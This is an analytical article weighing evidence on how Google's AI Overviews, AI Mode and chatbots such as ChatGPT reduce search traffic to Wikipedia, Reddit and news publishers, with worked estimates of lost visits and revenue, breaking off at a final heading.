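Google dismissed Pew's study for its "flawed methodology and skewed queryset", PPC Land reported. The study does have weaknesses. Pew collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, after the searches had taken place, so it must have misjudged whether some people had seen an overview. This error would tend to make searches with and without an overview look more alike than they were. The difference in clicks remained when Chapekis and colleagues controlled for the wording and length of searches and for each person's habits, but they don't claim that overviews caused it. The two experiments have since supplied the missing evidence about cause.

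### What happened to Wikipedia

Both experiments followed people, while a study of Wikipedia measures traffic to the website. It uses the monthly counts that Wikipedia's operator publishes of how many readers reach each article from a search engine. Google gave overviews to all American users in May 2024 but didn't bring them to the European Union until early 2025. About 40% of visits to the English Wikipedia come from the United States, while readers of the German and French editions are mostly in Europe.

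Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared each English article with the article on the same subject in German or French. Economists used the same method, difference-in-differences, to study the closure of Google News in Spain. The German or French article shows what might have happened to the English one without AI overviews.

The averages for nearly 500,000 pairs of English and German articles show how it works. From December 2023 to April 2024, an English article received 4,222 visits a month from search engines on average. From May to December 2024, it received 3,559, or 84.3% as many. The German articles kept 89.2% of their visits over the same period. If the English articles had followed the German trend, they would have kept 89.2% as well. Dividing one figure by the other gives

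84.3% / 89.2% = 94.5%

so the English articles received about 5.5% fewer search visits than the German trend implied. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan give the exact figure as 5.45%, and as 4.82% for the comparison with French. They put the loss at about 100 million visits a month. English search visits fell by almost 16% in total, so most of that fall had a counterpart in languages whose readers mostly didn't have overviews.

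These figures are from October 2026. Earlier versions of the study compared English with other languages and found a fall of about 15%, which Xu and colleagues repeated in May. The result still depends heavily on the comparison language. When Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compare English with Japanese, they find a fall of 16.53%. They treat this only as support for the direction of the effect, because Japanese readers are less like English ones and the comparison has to stop before August 2024, when Google brought overviews to Japan.

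German and French are better comparisons. Earlier research found that people in the United States, Germany and France look for information online in similar ways, and most readers of the German and French editions had no overviews throughout the period. But the method assumes that visits in each language would have followed the same trend without overviews, which can't be observed directly. English and German visits moved closely together before May 2024, though not perfectly. If unrelated causes then pushed them apart by more than about 40% of their largest earlier divergence, the result would no longer be clearly different from zero. The study's best estimate is a fall of around 5%, though reporting it to two decimal places overstates its precision.

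It may seem odd that Wikipedia lost 5% when the experiments found losses of 40%. The experiments measured only searches that produced an overview. The Wikipedia study averages over all search visits, including those from other search engines, from countries that didn't yet have overviews, and from searches that didn't produce one. Suppose that 40% of English Wikipedia's search visits came from Americans, that Google supplied 90% of those, and that a third of the searches behind them produced an overview (the third is only an assumption). A 40% cut in clicks on the affected searches would then reduce the total by

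0.40 × 0.90 × 0.33 × 0.40 = 4.8%

The two results are therefore compatible. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan add that other websites may lose more than Wikipedia, and that the experiment's volunteers may search more than most people.

### ChatGPT sends few visitors

Researchers can't easily test ChatGPT's effect on clicks by hiding its answers, so the evidence comes from records of what people do. Shi and colleagues examined American households' desktop browsing records from October 2024 to July 2025 and found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to at least one visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries.

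Shi and colleagues counted a conversation as one session unless the user left it for more than an hour, so a session can contain many questions. The share of questions that led to a website visit would be even lower than the share of sessions. In July 2025, the only month with good data on individual messages, a visit followed 1.3% of them. But many people open ChatGPT to draft a letter or fix some code, and they might never have visited a website for that. Among sessions that resemble web searches, the share leading to a visit could be well above 5.4%. The records don't include what people typed, so Shi and colleagues couldn't separate those sessions from the rest.

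They compared ChatGPT and Google within the same households and alongside similar browsing, and the gap hardly changed. Nearly three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT made no recorded visit to a website from it in ten months. The records contain 168,000 visits from ChatGPT and 31 million from Google. Websites funded by advertising received a much smaller share of ChatGPT's visits than of Google's, while reference works, software tools and academic sites received a larger share.

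ChatGPT could also reduce visits to publishers by replacing some ordinary searches. Households that began to use it regularly searched more on Google, Bing and Yahoo for the first few weeks, and then less. After 20 to 30 weeks, their searches were down by about 39% of the earlier average. But households chose when to start, and whatever prompted them, such as a new job or a course, could also have changed how much they searched.

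For better evidence on cause, Shi and colleagues looked at 5 February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. They compared households that had been using ChatGPT without an account with households that used Google's Gemini. PPC Land reported a 9.4% fall in ordinary searching from the first version of the study. The November 2026 version drops that figure and finds no detectable change overall, but its margin of error is nearly four searches a week per household in either direction, so a moderate fall remains possible. Searching fell by about 36% among households that had searched little before, with no clear change among the rest.

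### Why Reddit gained

Not every website suffers from AI answers. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, found that people commented more on the discussion site Reddit after AI Overviews spread. Google bars Reddit's sexually explicit communities from overviews but not from ordinary search results, so the researchers used them as a comparison group. They compared about 71,000 ordinary communities with 34,000 explicit ones, before and after Google extended overviews to six more countries in August 2024. Relative to the explicit communities, daily comments in the ordinary ones rose by 12.0% and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%.

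Part of the estimated effect comes from the comparison group. The average ordinary community gained about 9.2 comments a day, while the average explicit one lost 3.4, and the method adds that loss to the gain. If something other than overviews made explicit communities quieter, the estimate is too high. Comments are also an indirect measure of visits because most readers don't comment, although a rise in the number of commenters does suggest more readers.

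The rise was more than twice as large in communities built on opinions, advice and personal experience as in those built on facts. Zhang and colleagues explain this with two opposing effects, similar to those economists found with Google News. An overview can replace a visit by supplying a fact, but it can also lead people to a discussion they would not otherwise have found and will want to read in full.

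After Google launched AI Mode worldwide in August 2025, the advantage of experience-based communities disappeared for comments and shrank by 59% for commenters. In AI Mode, people can ask a follow-up question instead of opening the discussion. Reddit may be a poor guide to other websites. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point out that overviews cite it very often, even though it doesn't rank near the top of the ordinary results for many searches. Overviews make a site in that position more visible, while a site that already ranked first mostly stands to lose from them.

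An experiment with AI search for news also offers publishers some encouragement. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports that readers with AI answers opened fewer articles per search but searched more often, so each reader opened slightly more articles overall. The researchers caution that this may depend on who runs the search. If readers do their extra searching on Google or Perplexity, those companies may benefit from the added activity without publishers gaining any readers.

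### Google's answer

Google doesn't accept that fewer clicks leave publishers worse off. According to PPC Land, Liz Reid, a vice-president responsible for Search, has described the clicks people make after seeing an overview as "higher-quality clicks", with more intent to buy and longer visits. This is reasonable, because if an overview answers the trivial questions, the people who still click may be those with a serious interest.

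If the click-through rate falls by 39.8% and a publisher's links appear as often as before, each remaining visit has to bring in 66% more revenue to make up for the lost visits.

Agarwal and Sen looked for a difference in the quality of visits in their June revision. They measured how often people pressed the back button to return to Google, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed on the page. Visits from people who saw overviews were no better by any of these measures.

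The test compares averages, so it is less sensitive than it sounds. Overviews would have prevented about 40% of the clicks in the group without them. If those visits had been half as long as the others, the group's average visit would have been only 20% shorter. The experiment could therefore have missed a modest difference in quality, but a 66% improvement in the remaining visits should have been hard to miss. It did not record purchases or subscriptions, so Reid's claim about intent to buy, which would benefit shops more than newspapers if true, is still untested.

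Google also argues that overviews make search more useful, which could lead people to search more and so visit more websites. In the two-week experiment, people with overviews made about 98 searches and people without them made about 93, a difference well within the margin of error. Any additional searching did not make up for the lost clicks. On the searches that produced overviews, people who saw them made about 16 organic clicks, against 23.5 for people who didn't, and those totals already reflect any change in how often people searched. A slow change in habits over several years could still support Google's argument, but a two-week experiment could not detect it.

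People in both groups gave nearly identical ratings for satisfaction, the quality of information and the ease of finding it. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, concludes that the experiment "dismantles the main defense" Google has offered. The headline on her article goes too far in saying that overviews give users nothing, because an overview might save someone a few seconds on many searches without changing the rating out of five that they give Google two weeks later. But the survey could detect a large difference, since the AI Mode group's ratings were about a point lower. If overviews were a great improvement, people who lost them for two weeks would probably have given lower ratings.

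*What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google also objects to the Wikipedia study's use of referrals as a measure. Referral counts do miss some visits. Someone might see a newspaper's name in an overview and type in its address the next day, and the newspaper's records would not connect that visit with Google. Referral counts can also understate a loss, because readers who reach one Wikipedia article from a search engine often go on to others, and those later page views are lost along with the first. Agarwal and Sen's main result doesn't depend on referral records, since their extension recorded clicks as people made them.

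## How much traffic publishers have lost, and how much of it AI explains

Lanzone's figure of 60% to 70% is too high for publishers' total traffic, but some publishers have lost that much of their search traffic. The broadest figures come from Chartbeat, an audience-measurement software company that counts pageviews on thousands of publishers' sites. Google Search referrals to hundreds of those publishers fell 40% from July 2025 to July 2026, Abu-Fadel reported in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (2026). The spread of AI Overviews probably explains about a quarter of that fall at an average site, and more at sites that mainly answer questions.

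### The fall in search visits

Chartbeat said the decline was twice as steep as the previous year's, so the earlier decline was about 20%. A publisher that lost 20% and then 40% of its visits from Google Search would have kept 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of them, a loss of 52%. If Lanzone meant search visits over two years, his range is only somewhat above this average loss.

These figures depend heavily on the starting month. *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that Google search referrals to publishers fell by a third in the year to November 2025, but by only 21% since May 2023. Both can be true only if referrals rose by about 18% between May 2023 and November 2024, the month of the US presidential election. The July figures avoid that peak, so they are a better guide.

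Small sites have lost the largest share of their search traffic. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) reports a 60% fall for sites with 1,000 to 10,000 pageviews a day, 47% for those with up to 100,000, and 22% for larger ones. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) and *The digital world disruption* (2026) both describe these figures as changes over two years, but Chartbeat's heading is "YoY Change in Search", meaning year on year. The same Chartbeat page mentions two years, but in a sentence about traffic from all sources.

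A rough calculation also suggests that small sites' 60% loss took place over one year. Most of what Chartbeat counts as search comes from Google Search and Google Discover, a feed of articles that Google shows on phones without a query. In the year to December 2025, pageviews from Google Search fell 34% and those from Discover fell 16%. PPC Land reported that Discover supplied 14.9% of pageviews worldwide in February 2026 and Google Search 5.8%. Given those shares, the two falls combine to 22%, the same as the figure for large sites, which presumably supply most of the network's pageviews. The 60% is therefore a one-year loss, which puts small sites at the bottom of Lanzone's range.

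Some individual publishers are in that range too, though their figures measure different things over different periods:

| Publisher | What fell | Period | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People Inc. | Google search referrals | Two years | 70% |
| Charleston Crafted, a home-improvement blog | All traffic | March to May 2024 | 70% |
| Business Insider | Search traffic | April 2022 to April 2025 | 55% |
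| HuffPost | Search referrals | April 2022 to April 2025 | About 50% |
| Ziff Davis, owner of CNET and IGN | Google referrals | Reported in November 2026 | About 37% |
| 19 members of Digital Content Next, a trade group | Google traffic | May to June 2025 | 1% to 25% |

The first four rows come from AdExchanger's *The AI Search Reckoning Is Dismantling Open Web Traffic*. The Ziff Davis figure comes from Southern (2026), in *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*, and the trade group's figure comes from Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*. Publishers with large losses are more likely to talk to reporters, so the top of the table is weak evidence of how common such losses are.

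AI can also easily be blamed for losses in the table that it didn't cause. Google brought overviews to all American users in mid-May 2024, so they can't explain most of what Charleston Crafted lost between March and May. A likelier cause is the large update to its ranking system that Google started that March. Business Insider's decline covers three years, and overviews were generally available for only the last of them.

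### The Daily Mail's 89%

DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail* and *Metro*, told the British competition regulator that click-through rates had fallen by "as much as 89%" in 2025, and attributed this to AI Overviews. This is one of the most alarming figures in the debate, but it is a worst case and doesn't measure traffic.

Suppose a newspaper gets 40% of its visits from search, and overviews appear on a quarter of the searches that used to bring those visits. Even if overviews cut clicks on those searches by the full 89%, the newspaper would lose about 22% of its search visits, or about 9% of all its visits.

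The company's averages are less extreme. A Mail Online executive said in May 2025 that the site's links had an average click-through rate of 13% on desktop computers and 20% on phones, according to AdExchanger. With an overview at the top of the page, the rates were 5% and 7%. Those rates are 62% and 65% lower, which is within Lanzone's range, and he may have heard similar figures. But they come from different searches, so some of the gap may be due to the kinds of question that trigger an overview.

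### From search visits to all visits

Search supplied 12% of North American publishers' pageviews in the third quarter of 2026, down from 21% a year earlier, according to *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds* (Rijo, 2026). The share fell in nine of the ten regions Chartbeat tracks, including Central Asia, where it dropped from 53% to 33%. It rose only in Africa, from 41% to 46%. Southern (2026) cautions in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* that search's share can fall because other traffic has grown.

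A simple sum shows what the fall in search could do to a site's total. Take 100 pageviews today, 12 of them from search. If search traffic has fallen by 40%, those 12 were once 12 / 0.6 = 20. If the other 88 have held steady, the total used to be 108, and the loss is

8 / 108 = 7.4%

This is about a ninth of the fall that Lanzone described. The estimate is only approximate, because it combines a figure for Google Search at publishers generally with one for all search traffic in North America. It implies that search used to supply 18.5% of pageviews, but Chartbeat had measured 21%. If search started at 21% and other sources again held steady, search traffic would have had to fall by 49%, and total traffic by 10%.

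The assumption that other sources hold steady understates Google's effect on publishers' traffic. Chartbeat classifies each pageview by where the reader was just before, so someone who arrives from a search engine and opens two more articles adds one search pageview and two internal ones. Internal pageviews make up about 41% of the total at news sites. If people who come from search browse as much as everyone else, a site that loses them also loses those later pageviews, and the 7.4% becomes about 12%.

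Chartbeat nevertheless says that overall traffic in its network "remains steady". If that is true in North America, pageviews from sources other than search must have risen by about 11% in a year, from 79 to 88 of every 100. *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reported growth in direct visits, internal traffic and "dark social", meaning visits from emails, apps and private messages that don't reveal where the reader came from. Dark social rose from about 7% of traffic in 2024 to 10% in January 2026.

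Total pageviews could stay roughly steady even if many small sites lost most of their readers, because by Chartbeat's definitions a large site has at least ten times the pageviews of any small one, and often hundreds of times as many. Chartbeat also has some interest in presenting the change as a "redistribution", since it advises publishers to invest in keeping readers on their sites and sells its software as a way to do that.

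Flynn and Fischer reported a much steeper fall of 30% in total visits to leading American news sites, but the series starts at the election peak and ends in August, usually a quiet month for news. Search could not have caused the whole fall. If search supplied 21 of every 100 pageviews and about 40 came from within the site, search started roughly 35% of visits (21 of the remaining 60). Losing half of those would cut total visits by less than a fifth. The rest of the fall must come from readers who used to arrive some other way or who had been following the election.

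### What chatbots send back

Chatbots have replaced very little of the lost traffic. Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated* reports that pageviews from ChatGPT more than tripled in a year, but all chatbots together still supplied less than 1% of pageviews. The search-marketing company Conductor put the share at about 1%. Even if all these pageviews were new, they would replace at most one of the eight pageviews lost from search in the calculation above. Some visits from chatbot apps may be counted as dark social, so the true share could be a little higher.

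The traffic chatbots send to publishers is unevenly spread and hard to rely on. Articles on home and garden sites received an average of 10.6 pageviews from AI services, compared with 4.8 for articles on news sites. Publishers of how-to advice, whose subjects attract many AI Overviews, therefore get back slightly more visits than newspapers do. But ChatGPT's referrals to websites fell 52% between July and August 2025, while its citations of Wikipedia, Reddit and the technology site TechRadar rose 53%, according to an analyst at the marketing company Profound quoted by AdExchanger. A publisher that depended on those visits could have lost them within weeks because ChatGPT began citing other sources more often.

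### Searches without a click

Google was sending a shrinking share of searchers to other websites long before it wrote answers with AI. SparkToro, an audience-research company, first published figures on this in 2019. SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026) gives these shares of American Google searches that ended without a click:

| Year | Zero-click searches | Source of the data |
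|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 45% | Jumpshot |
| 2019 | 49% | Jumpshot |
| 2024 | 60.45% | Datos |
| January to April 2026 | 68.01% | Similarweb |

Two-thirds of the rise since 2016 had happened by 2024, the year Google launched AI Overviews. The pace has picked up since, from about 2.3 percentage points a year between 2019 and 2024 to about 3.8. SparkToro says the acceleration was "almost certainly driven by" AI Overviews, which is plausible, but the data can't establish it. The series combines user panels from three companies, a comparison SparkToro itself describes as "a bit of apples and oranges". A difference between the last two panels could account for some of the acceleration.

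The 2026 figure leaves out searches in Google's mobile app. SparkToro expects that including them would raise the figure, because Google answers more questions directly there. But the method used for phones, which supply two-thirds of the weighted total, could inflate the figure. SparkToro treated a phone search as over after ten seconds without activity, so someone who read an overview for fifteen seconds and then opened a source could count as never having clicked.

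"Zero-click" searches also include those that led only to another search. A click on anything else counts as a click, including ads and Google's own services, so a person who rephrases a query twice before opening a page adds two zero-click searches and one with a click. The share of searches that led to another search rose by 7.2 points between 2024 and 2026, nearly as much as the zero-click share. Publishers lose no visits if people search three times instead of twice before opening the same page, so the zero-click rate is a poor measure of lost visits, though it is good evidence that the trend began before AI answers.

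### What the spread of AI Overviews can explain

The experiment that hid AI Overviews implied that they remove about 16% of all organic clicks. That figure compares search with overviews to search without them. The 40% fall in Google referrals is measured from July 2025, when Google had already been showing overviews for more than a year, so only their spread since then can help to explain it. The two figures therefore don't show that AI caused two-fifths of the fall.

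Similarweb estimated that overviews appeared on 15% of American searches in mid-2025 and 43% in mid-2026. With the 38% cut that the experiment found on affected searches, the clicks that remained in each year, as a share of those there would have been without overviews, were

2025: 1 − 0.15 × 0.38 = 94.3%

2026: 1 − 0.43 × 0.38 = 83.7%

The second figure is 11% lower than the first, so the spread of overviews accounts for roughly a quarter of the 40% fall in Google referrals that year. In the Wikipedia study, overviews seemed to explain about a third of the fall in the English edition's search visits in 2024.

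Overviews will explain a larger share of the loss for publishers whose readers ask questions. But even if overviews had gone from none of a publisher's searches to all of them in a single year, an effect of 38% would fall just short of the average decline. A site that used to rank first could lose more, since overviews at the top of the page cut its clicks by nearly half. So could a site whose readers mostly search on phones, which the experiment didn't cover. Chartbeat's publishers are also spread over many countries, where overviews may have arrived later or spread faster.

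AI can take visits in ways this calculation leaves out, most obviously through AI Mode. But AI Mode received only 0.34% of American searches in early 2026, by SparkToro's count. Google said use of AI Mode was more than doubling every quarter, which would bring it to about 1% by July. Even if nobody in AI Mode clicked on anything, that share would explain very little of the 40%, although SparkToro's count again omits Google's app.

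Chatbots probably matter more, because someone who asks ChatGPT may never search. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that people who start using chatbots make fewer web searches. SparkToro estimates that a little over 20% of Americans use an AI tool at least ten times a month. If all of them cut their searching by 39%, as households that adopted ChatGPT did after some months, Americans would make about 8% fewer searches. That reduction would have built up over several years, and ChatGPT may not have caused all of the households' decline. Adding all of it to the effect of overviews brings the total to only about 18%.

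Google disputes that there has been a general decline. Liz Reid, its head of search, has said that the overall number of clicks is "relatively stable", Abu-Fadel noted. Google counts clicks to every kind of website, so its total could hold steady while visits shift from publishers to shops, forums and video sites. There is some sign of this, as Google's share of visits to 75,000 websites tracked by the marketing company Ahrefs fell by about 22% between June 2025 and May 2026, roughly half the relative fall in search's share at North American publishers.

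### Rankings, Discover, social media and the news

A second set of figures suggests that something besides AI Overviews is reducing clicks. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found that click-through rates fell 41% between September 2024 and September 2025 on searches without an overview, where overviews can't directly take clicks. The agency's data may not be typical of publishers, and the searches without overviews in 2025 may differ from those in 2024. But a fall this large makes it risky to attribute every click lost after 2024 to AI.

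Changes to Google's rankings are another possible explanation for lost traffic. Google periodically revises its ranking formula in "core updates", and publishers told Digiday that one update made their search traffic plunge for part of its 16-day rollout. Ranking changes mostly shift visits from one site to another, because when a site drops down the page, the sites that replace it gain. But they can still hurt publishers as a group if Google favours other kinds of page, such as Reddit discussions. Chartbeat's referral counts would show the loss, but not whether the publisher's link had moved down the page or an AI answer had appeared above it.

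Chartbeat counts Google Discover as search, which also makes it harder to tell how much of the lost traffic AI explains. Pageviews from Discover fell 16% in 2025, and Overviews can't have caused that directly, because they appear on results pages. For a time, growth in Discover hid the decline of ordinary search. Search supplied 19% of traffic to 565 American and British news sites in July 2025, little changed since 2019, but only because Discover had become the main source of visits from Google, according to Search Engine Land's *Google traffic to news publishers is steady, but it isn’t traditional Search*. Publishers who thought their search traffic was safe had come to rely on a feed that Google can change at will.

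Chartbeat counts visits from social media separately from Google referrals and found social visits broadly stable over two years, so they can't explain a fall in Google referrals. But social media can compete with Google for people's attention, and some people now look for restaurants or recipes on TikTok and Instagram. It also affects publishers' total traffic. The founder of the music site Stereogum blamed AI overviews most for its troubles but added that Facebook and X had made links less prominent. Clarkson-Bennett (2026), in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, argues that publishers had been losing direct visits, and searches for their own names, well before AI answers arrived. If so, publishers would still have fewer habitual readers even if they recovered every lost click from Google.

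The news cycle explains some of the figures better than others. Chartbeat's average weekly pageviews fell by 6%, from 7.64 billion in 2024 to 7.19 billion in 2025, which the company attributes to a quieter year after elections in the United States, India, Britain and elsewhere. But search traffic also fell by 40% between July 2025 and July 2026. News should have pushed it up, since July 2025 had no such elections and July 2026 had the closing stages of the football World Cup.

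The timing of the decline is hard to explain by a single cause. In Rijo's account of Chartbeat's quarterly figures, search supplied 20% or 21% of North American pageviews in each of the first three quarters of 2025, then 16%, 13%, 13% and 12% in the next four. Most of the loss therefore came within about six months. Reading habits rarely change that fast, which suggests that Google changed something. In *Global audience insights from the fourth quarter of 2025*, Chartbeat called the drop "likely a result of AI's growing impact on search". But between July and November 2025, just as publishers' search share began to fall, AI summaries became less common on the search phrases that Semrush monitors. Google could settle much of this by publishing monthly figures for the clicks it sends to publishers from searches with and without an AI summary, alongside changes in publishers' rankings.

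## Whether lost visits threaten publishers' survival

A fall in search visits threatens a publisher's survival only if the publisher can't absorb it by cutting costs or finding other income. By that test, a publisher that loses half its search traffic, lays off some staff and stays in business has suffered badly, but its survival wasn't threatened.

When Lanzone applied the word to publishers in general, he could have meant that some will close, that most will close, or that there will be less original reporting overall. Readers could lose a great deal of news without any closures if every newspaper dismissed a fifth of its reporters to survive. And a thousand sites that reword other people's recipes could close with little loss of original material.

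### What a visit is worth

If the average visitor opens two pages with four ads each, and advertisers pay $2.50 per thousand ads, a thousand visits bring in advertising income of

1,000 × 2 × 4 × $2.50 / 1,000 = $20

Affiliate sales, which earn the publisher a commission when a reader buys something through a link, can be worth more. Suppose one in 200 visits to a vacuum cleaner review leads to a $200 purchase, and the shop pays 4%. A thousand visits then earn $40. Many of these readers arrive from searches such as "best vacuum cleaner", so this income is especially exposed to changes in search.

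Subscriptions bring in far more money than ads, from far fewer people. Grant (2026) noted in *Everyone's bracing for the search apocalypse. But are we all feeling fine?* that a 2022 International News Media Association study of 166 publishers found that a median of 0.6% of visitors became subscribers. At that rate, a thousand visitors would produce six subscribers. If each pays $100, they bring in $600, which is 30 times what a thousand visits earn from ads in the example above. But the 0.6% presumably includes regular readers, and someone who visits once from a search is probably much less likely to subscribe.

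Visitors also give publishers data. A reader who registers or gives an email address can receive a newsletter, which brings them back without a search engine. Publishers can also charge more for ads when they know more about their readers.

Some visits are therefore much more valuable than others. Grant cites Syracuse.com, a local news site in New York State. After Google changed the ranking of its Discover feed in February 2026, the site lost 36% of its article placements there, mostly in Florida and California, while its New York audience held steady. Readers in Florida see national advertisers' ads, but a plumber in Syracuse has no use for those readers, and they are unlikely to subscribe.

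Ed Hyatt, who runs search strategy for the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, said at an event that "not every click is equal" (Guaglione, 2025, *How The Wall Street Journal is strategizing for 'Google zero'*). He also complained of "doomerism" among publishers. His newspaper relies largely on subscriptions and its parent company has a licensing deal with OpenAI, so he has less reason to worry than the owner of a recipe site.

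### When a loss of visits becomes a loss of money

Suppose a site gets 1,000,000 visits a month, earns $20 per thousand visits and costs $18,000 a month to run, leaving a monthly profit of $2,000. Its search visits then fall by 65%, the middle of Lanzone's range, and nothing else changes.

If half of the publisher's visits came from search, it loses 325,000 visits and $6,500 of income, turning its $2,000 profit into a $4,500 loss. If 15% came from search, it loses 97,500 visits and $1,950 of income, leaving a $50 profit.

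Income falls by the same fraction as total visits, so the site avoids a loss if that fraction is no larger than its profit margin, here 10%. With a 65% fall in search visits, it breaks even if search had supplied 15.4% of its visits.

The result also depends heavily on the size of the fall:

| Fall in search visits | Monthly result, half of visits from search | Monthly result, 15% from search |
|---|---|---|
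| 11% (the likely effect of the spread of AI Overviews in the year to mid-2026, at an average site) | $900 profit | $1,670 profit |
| 40% (the fall in Google referrals that Chartbeat measured over about the same year) | $2,000 loss | $800 profit |
| 65% (the middle of Lanzone's range) | $4,500 loss | $50 profit |

A year's spread of AI Overviews would therefore not have been enough on its own to turn an average site's 10% margin into a loss, although it could have done so together with whatever else reduced search visits. A site that answers how-to questions is in more danger. If overviews went from appearing in none of its searches to appearing in all of them, and cut clicks by the 38% that Agarwal and Sen measured, the site that gets half its visits from search would lose $1,800 a month.

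The example assumes that every visit earns the same amount. If a search visit earned half as much as any other visit, and the site's average stayed at $20 per thousand, the 65% fall would produce a loss of $2,333 instead of $4,500.

Whether the $4,500 loss threatens the site's survival depends on whether the owner can break even, either by cutting costs by a quarter or by raising income from $20 to $26.67 per thousand visits. Cutting costs could also reduce visits, because much of the money pays for the articles that attract them. After the fall, the site earns 75 cents for every dollar it spends. If visits shrank in proportion to spending, that ratio would stay the same, and no cut could save the site. Shrinking can work only if the owner can find spending that brings in few visits, such as spending on articles that hardly anyone reads.

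### Publishers that grew and publishers that shrank

The New York Times Company's digital advertising revenue rose 20.7% in the second quarter of 2026, to $114.0 million, PPC Land reported, and it had passed 12 million subscribers in 2025. Subscribers visit the site out of habit and see ads there, so subscription and advertising income support each other. Few publishers could copy this, since the company employs more than 3,000 people in its newsroom. Its growth doesn't rule out harm from AI, because it might have grown faster without AI answers.

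OpenAI, which the Times is suing, has offered more direct evidence. Its expert, the economist Avi Goldfarb, analysed data on individual users and found that adopting ChatGPT had no effect on their visits to the sites of the publishers in the lawsuit. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, but independent research found a similar pattern for large sites. *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,041 households that began using chatbots in 2022 and 2023. These households visited the most popular websites as often as before but visited smaller sites significantly less. Neither analysis measured the effect of Google's AI Overviews, which probably take more visits from publishers than ChatGPT does.

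Ziff Davis, another publisher suing OpenAI, has had more mixed results. Its revenue grew 3.5% in 2025, and OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that its annual report for that year did not name generative AI as a material risk. In August 2026, however, the company recorded a $54.8 million goodwill impairment on its health sites as their advertising revenue fell. A goodwill impairment is a non-cash charge that a company records when a business is worth less than its books had stated, and it usually means the company expects lower profits.

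AI is a plausible cause, because people ask search engines many questions about health. Index Exchange, an advertising exchange, counted the ad requests it received from 1,200 publishers' pages during 2025. According to Grant, requests fell by 14% on average and by 40% to 50% for health and careers, but by 7% for news and politics. Index Exchange attributed the small fall for news to its "significantly lower exposure to AI overviews", which fits the low rate for politics in the audit by Xu and colleagues. But subjects differ in other ways, such as how Google's ranking updates affect them. An impairment also depends partly on how much the company originally paid for the business.

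Business Insider, whose search traffic had fallen 55% in three years, cut about 21% of its staff in May 2025. Its chief executive, Barbara Peng, wrote of the need to "endure extreme traffic drops outside of our control", according to Futurism's *End of Org Search As We Know It*. The lost traffic is a believable reason for the cuts, though AI Overviews arrived too late to explain the whole decline in traffic.

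In an older case, a search engine badly damaged a site without using generative AI, although the site survived. CelebrityNetWorth, which estimates famous people's wealth, lost two-thirds of its traffic and laid off half its staff after Google began showing celebrities' net worths in its own answer box, its founder said in an interview cited by Fortune (2023). The founder's explanation is credible because a net worth is a single number, so people who see it in the answer box have little reason to visit the site.

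Closures are harder to trace to AI search than staff cuts are. A one-person site can close without layoffs or published accounts, and it may also have been losing visits to ranking changes. Some closures are still very likely. Chartbeat found that search visits to small sites fell by 60% on average, so a small site that got half of its visits from search would typically have lost 30% of its traffic. Some owners can keep going for a while by paying themselves less, but others will leave for better-paid work. The claim that most publishers will close needs much more support, because it would have to hold even for those that get most of their readers and income from sources other than search.

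### What newspaper executives expect

Many newspapers seem to be in that position. In August 2026, the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, a nonprofit that supports local news, and Blue Engine Collaborative, which advises news publishers, released a poll of newspaper executives. Two-thirds said Google search supplied a third or less of their traffic. About the same share expected search referrals to fall by at least 25% over the next 12 months, and the rest expected no change.

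Grant, who wrote up the results for Blue Engine, concluded that many executives had already experienced the worst of the decline and might even be too pessimistic. Glaser (2026) expressed this as "The worst may already be priced in" in *Google search continues its march into oblivion*, published in the Lenfest Institute's newsletter.

The executives' answers only partly support this. A newspaper that gets a third of its traffic from search and loses a quarter of that in a year would lose about 8% of its total traffic. The invented site could absorb that loss, but would have little of its 10% margin left. The poll also missed anyone whose paper had already closed. Grant did not state how many people took part, and the four questions covered traffic, plans and spending on Google ads, but not profits.

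The poll is better evidence of how newspapers are adapting. Half of the respondents named email, text messages or data collected directly from readers as their way to cope. *The Santa Fe New Mexican* gets between a third and half of its traffic from search, and its publisher, Patrick Dorsey, said that email and unpaid social media posts had been its largest areas of growth. Grant also cites research by the consultancy Mather, which found that publishers were losing casual readers faster than loyal ones. One would expect this if search visitors are mostly casual, and it suggests that the readers who bring in the most money are staying.

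Media executives may have underestimated how far search traffic will fall. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism surveyed 280 media leaders in 51 countries for its 2026 report on industry trends. They expected search referrals to fall by 43% over three years, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. Chartbeat then measured a 40% fall in the year to July 2026. Part of that fall had already happened when the leaders answered, but if search visits keep dropping at a similar rate, the three-year decline will be larger than they forecast.

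MediaPost's *The Plight Of Publishers* reported that 53% of leaders in the same survey were confident about their own company's prospects, but only 38% were confident about the future of journalism. Many evidently think their companies can survive while journalism as a whole declines. Search is only one reason for their doubts about journalism, since they were also worried about political attacks on journalists and the loss of American foreign aid. Digiday's *Dow Jones, Business Insider and other publishers on AI-driven search* describes a smaller survey of 40 people in publishing in late 2025. Only 19%, or about eight people, named traffic losses from AI as the industry's biggest challenge for the coming year, although no other answer was more popular.

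### What the head of ChatGPT wrote

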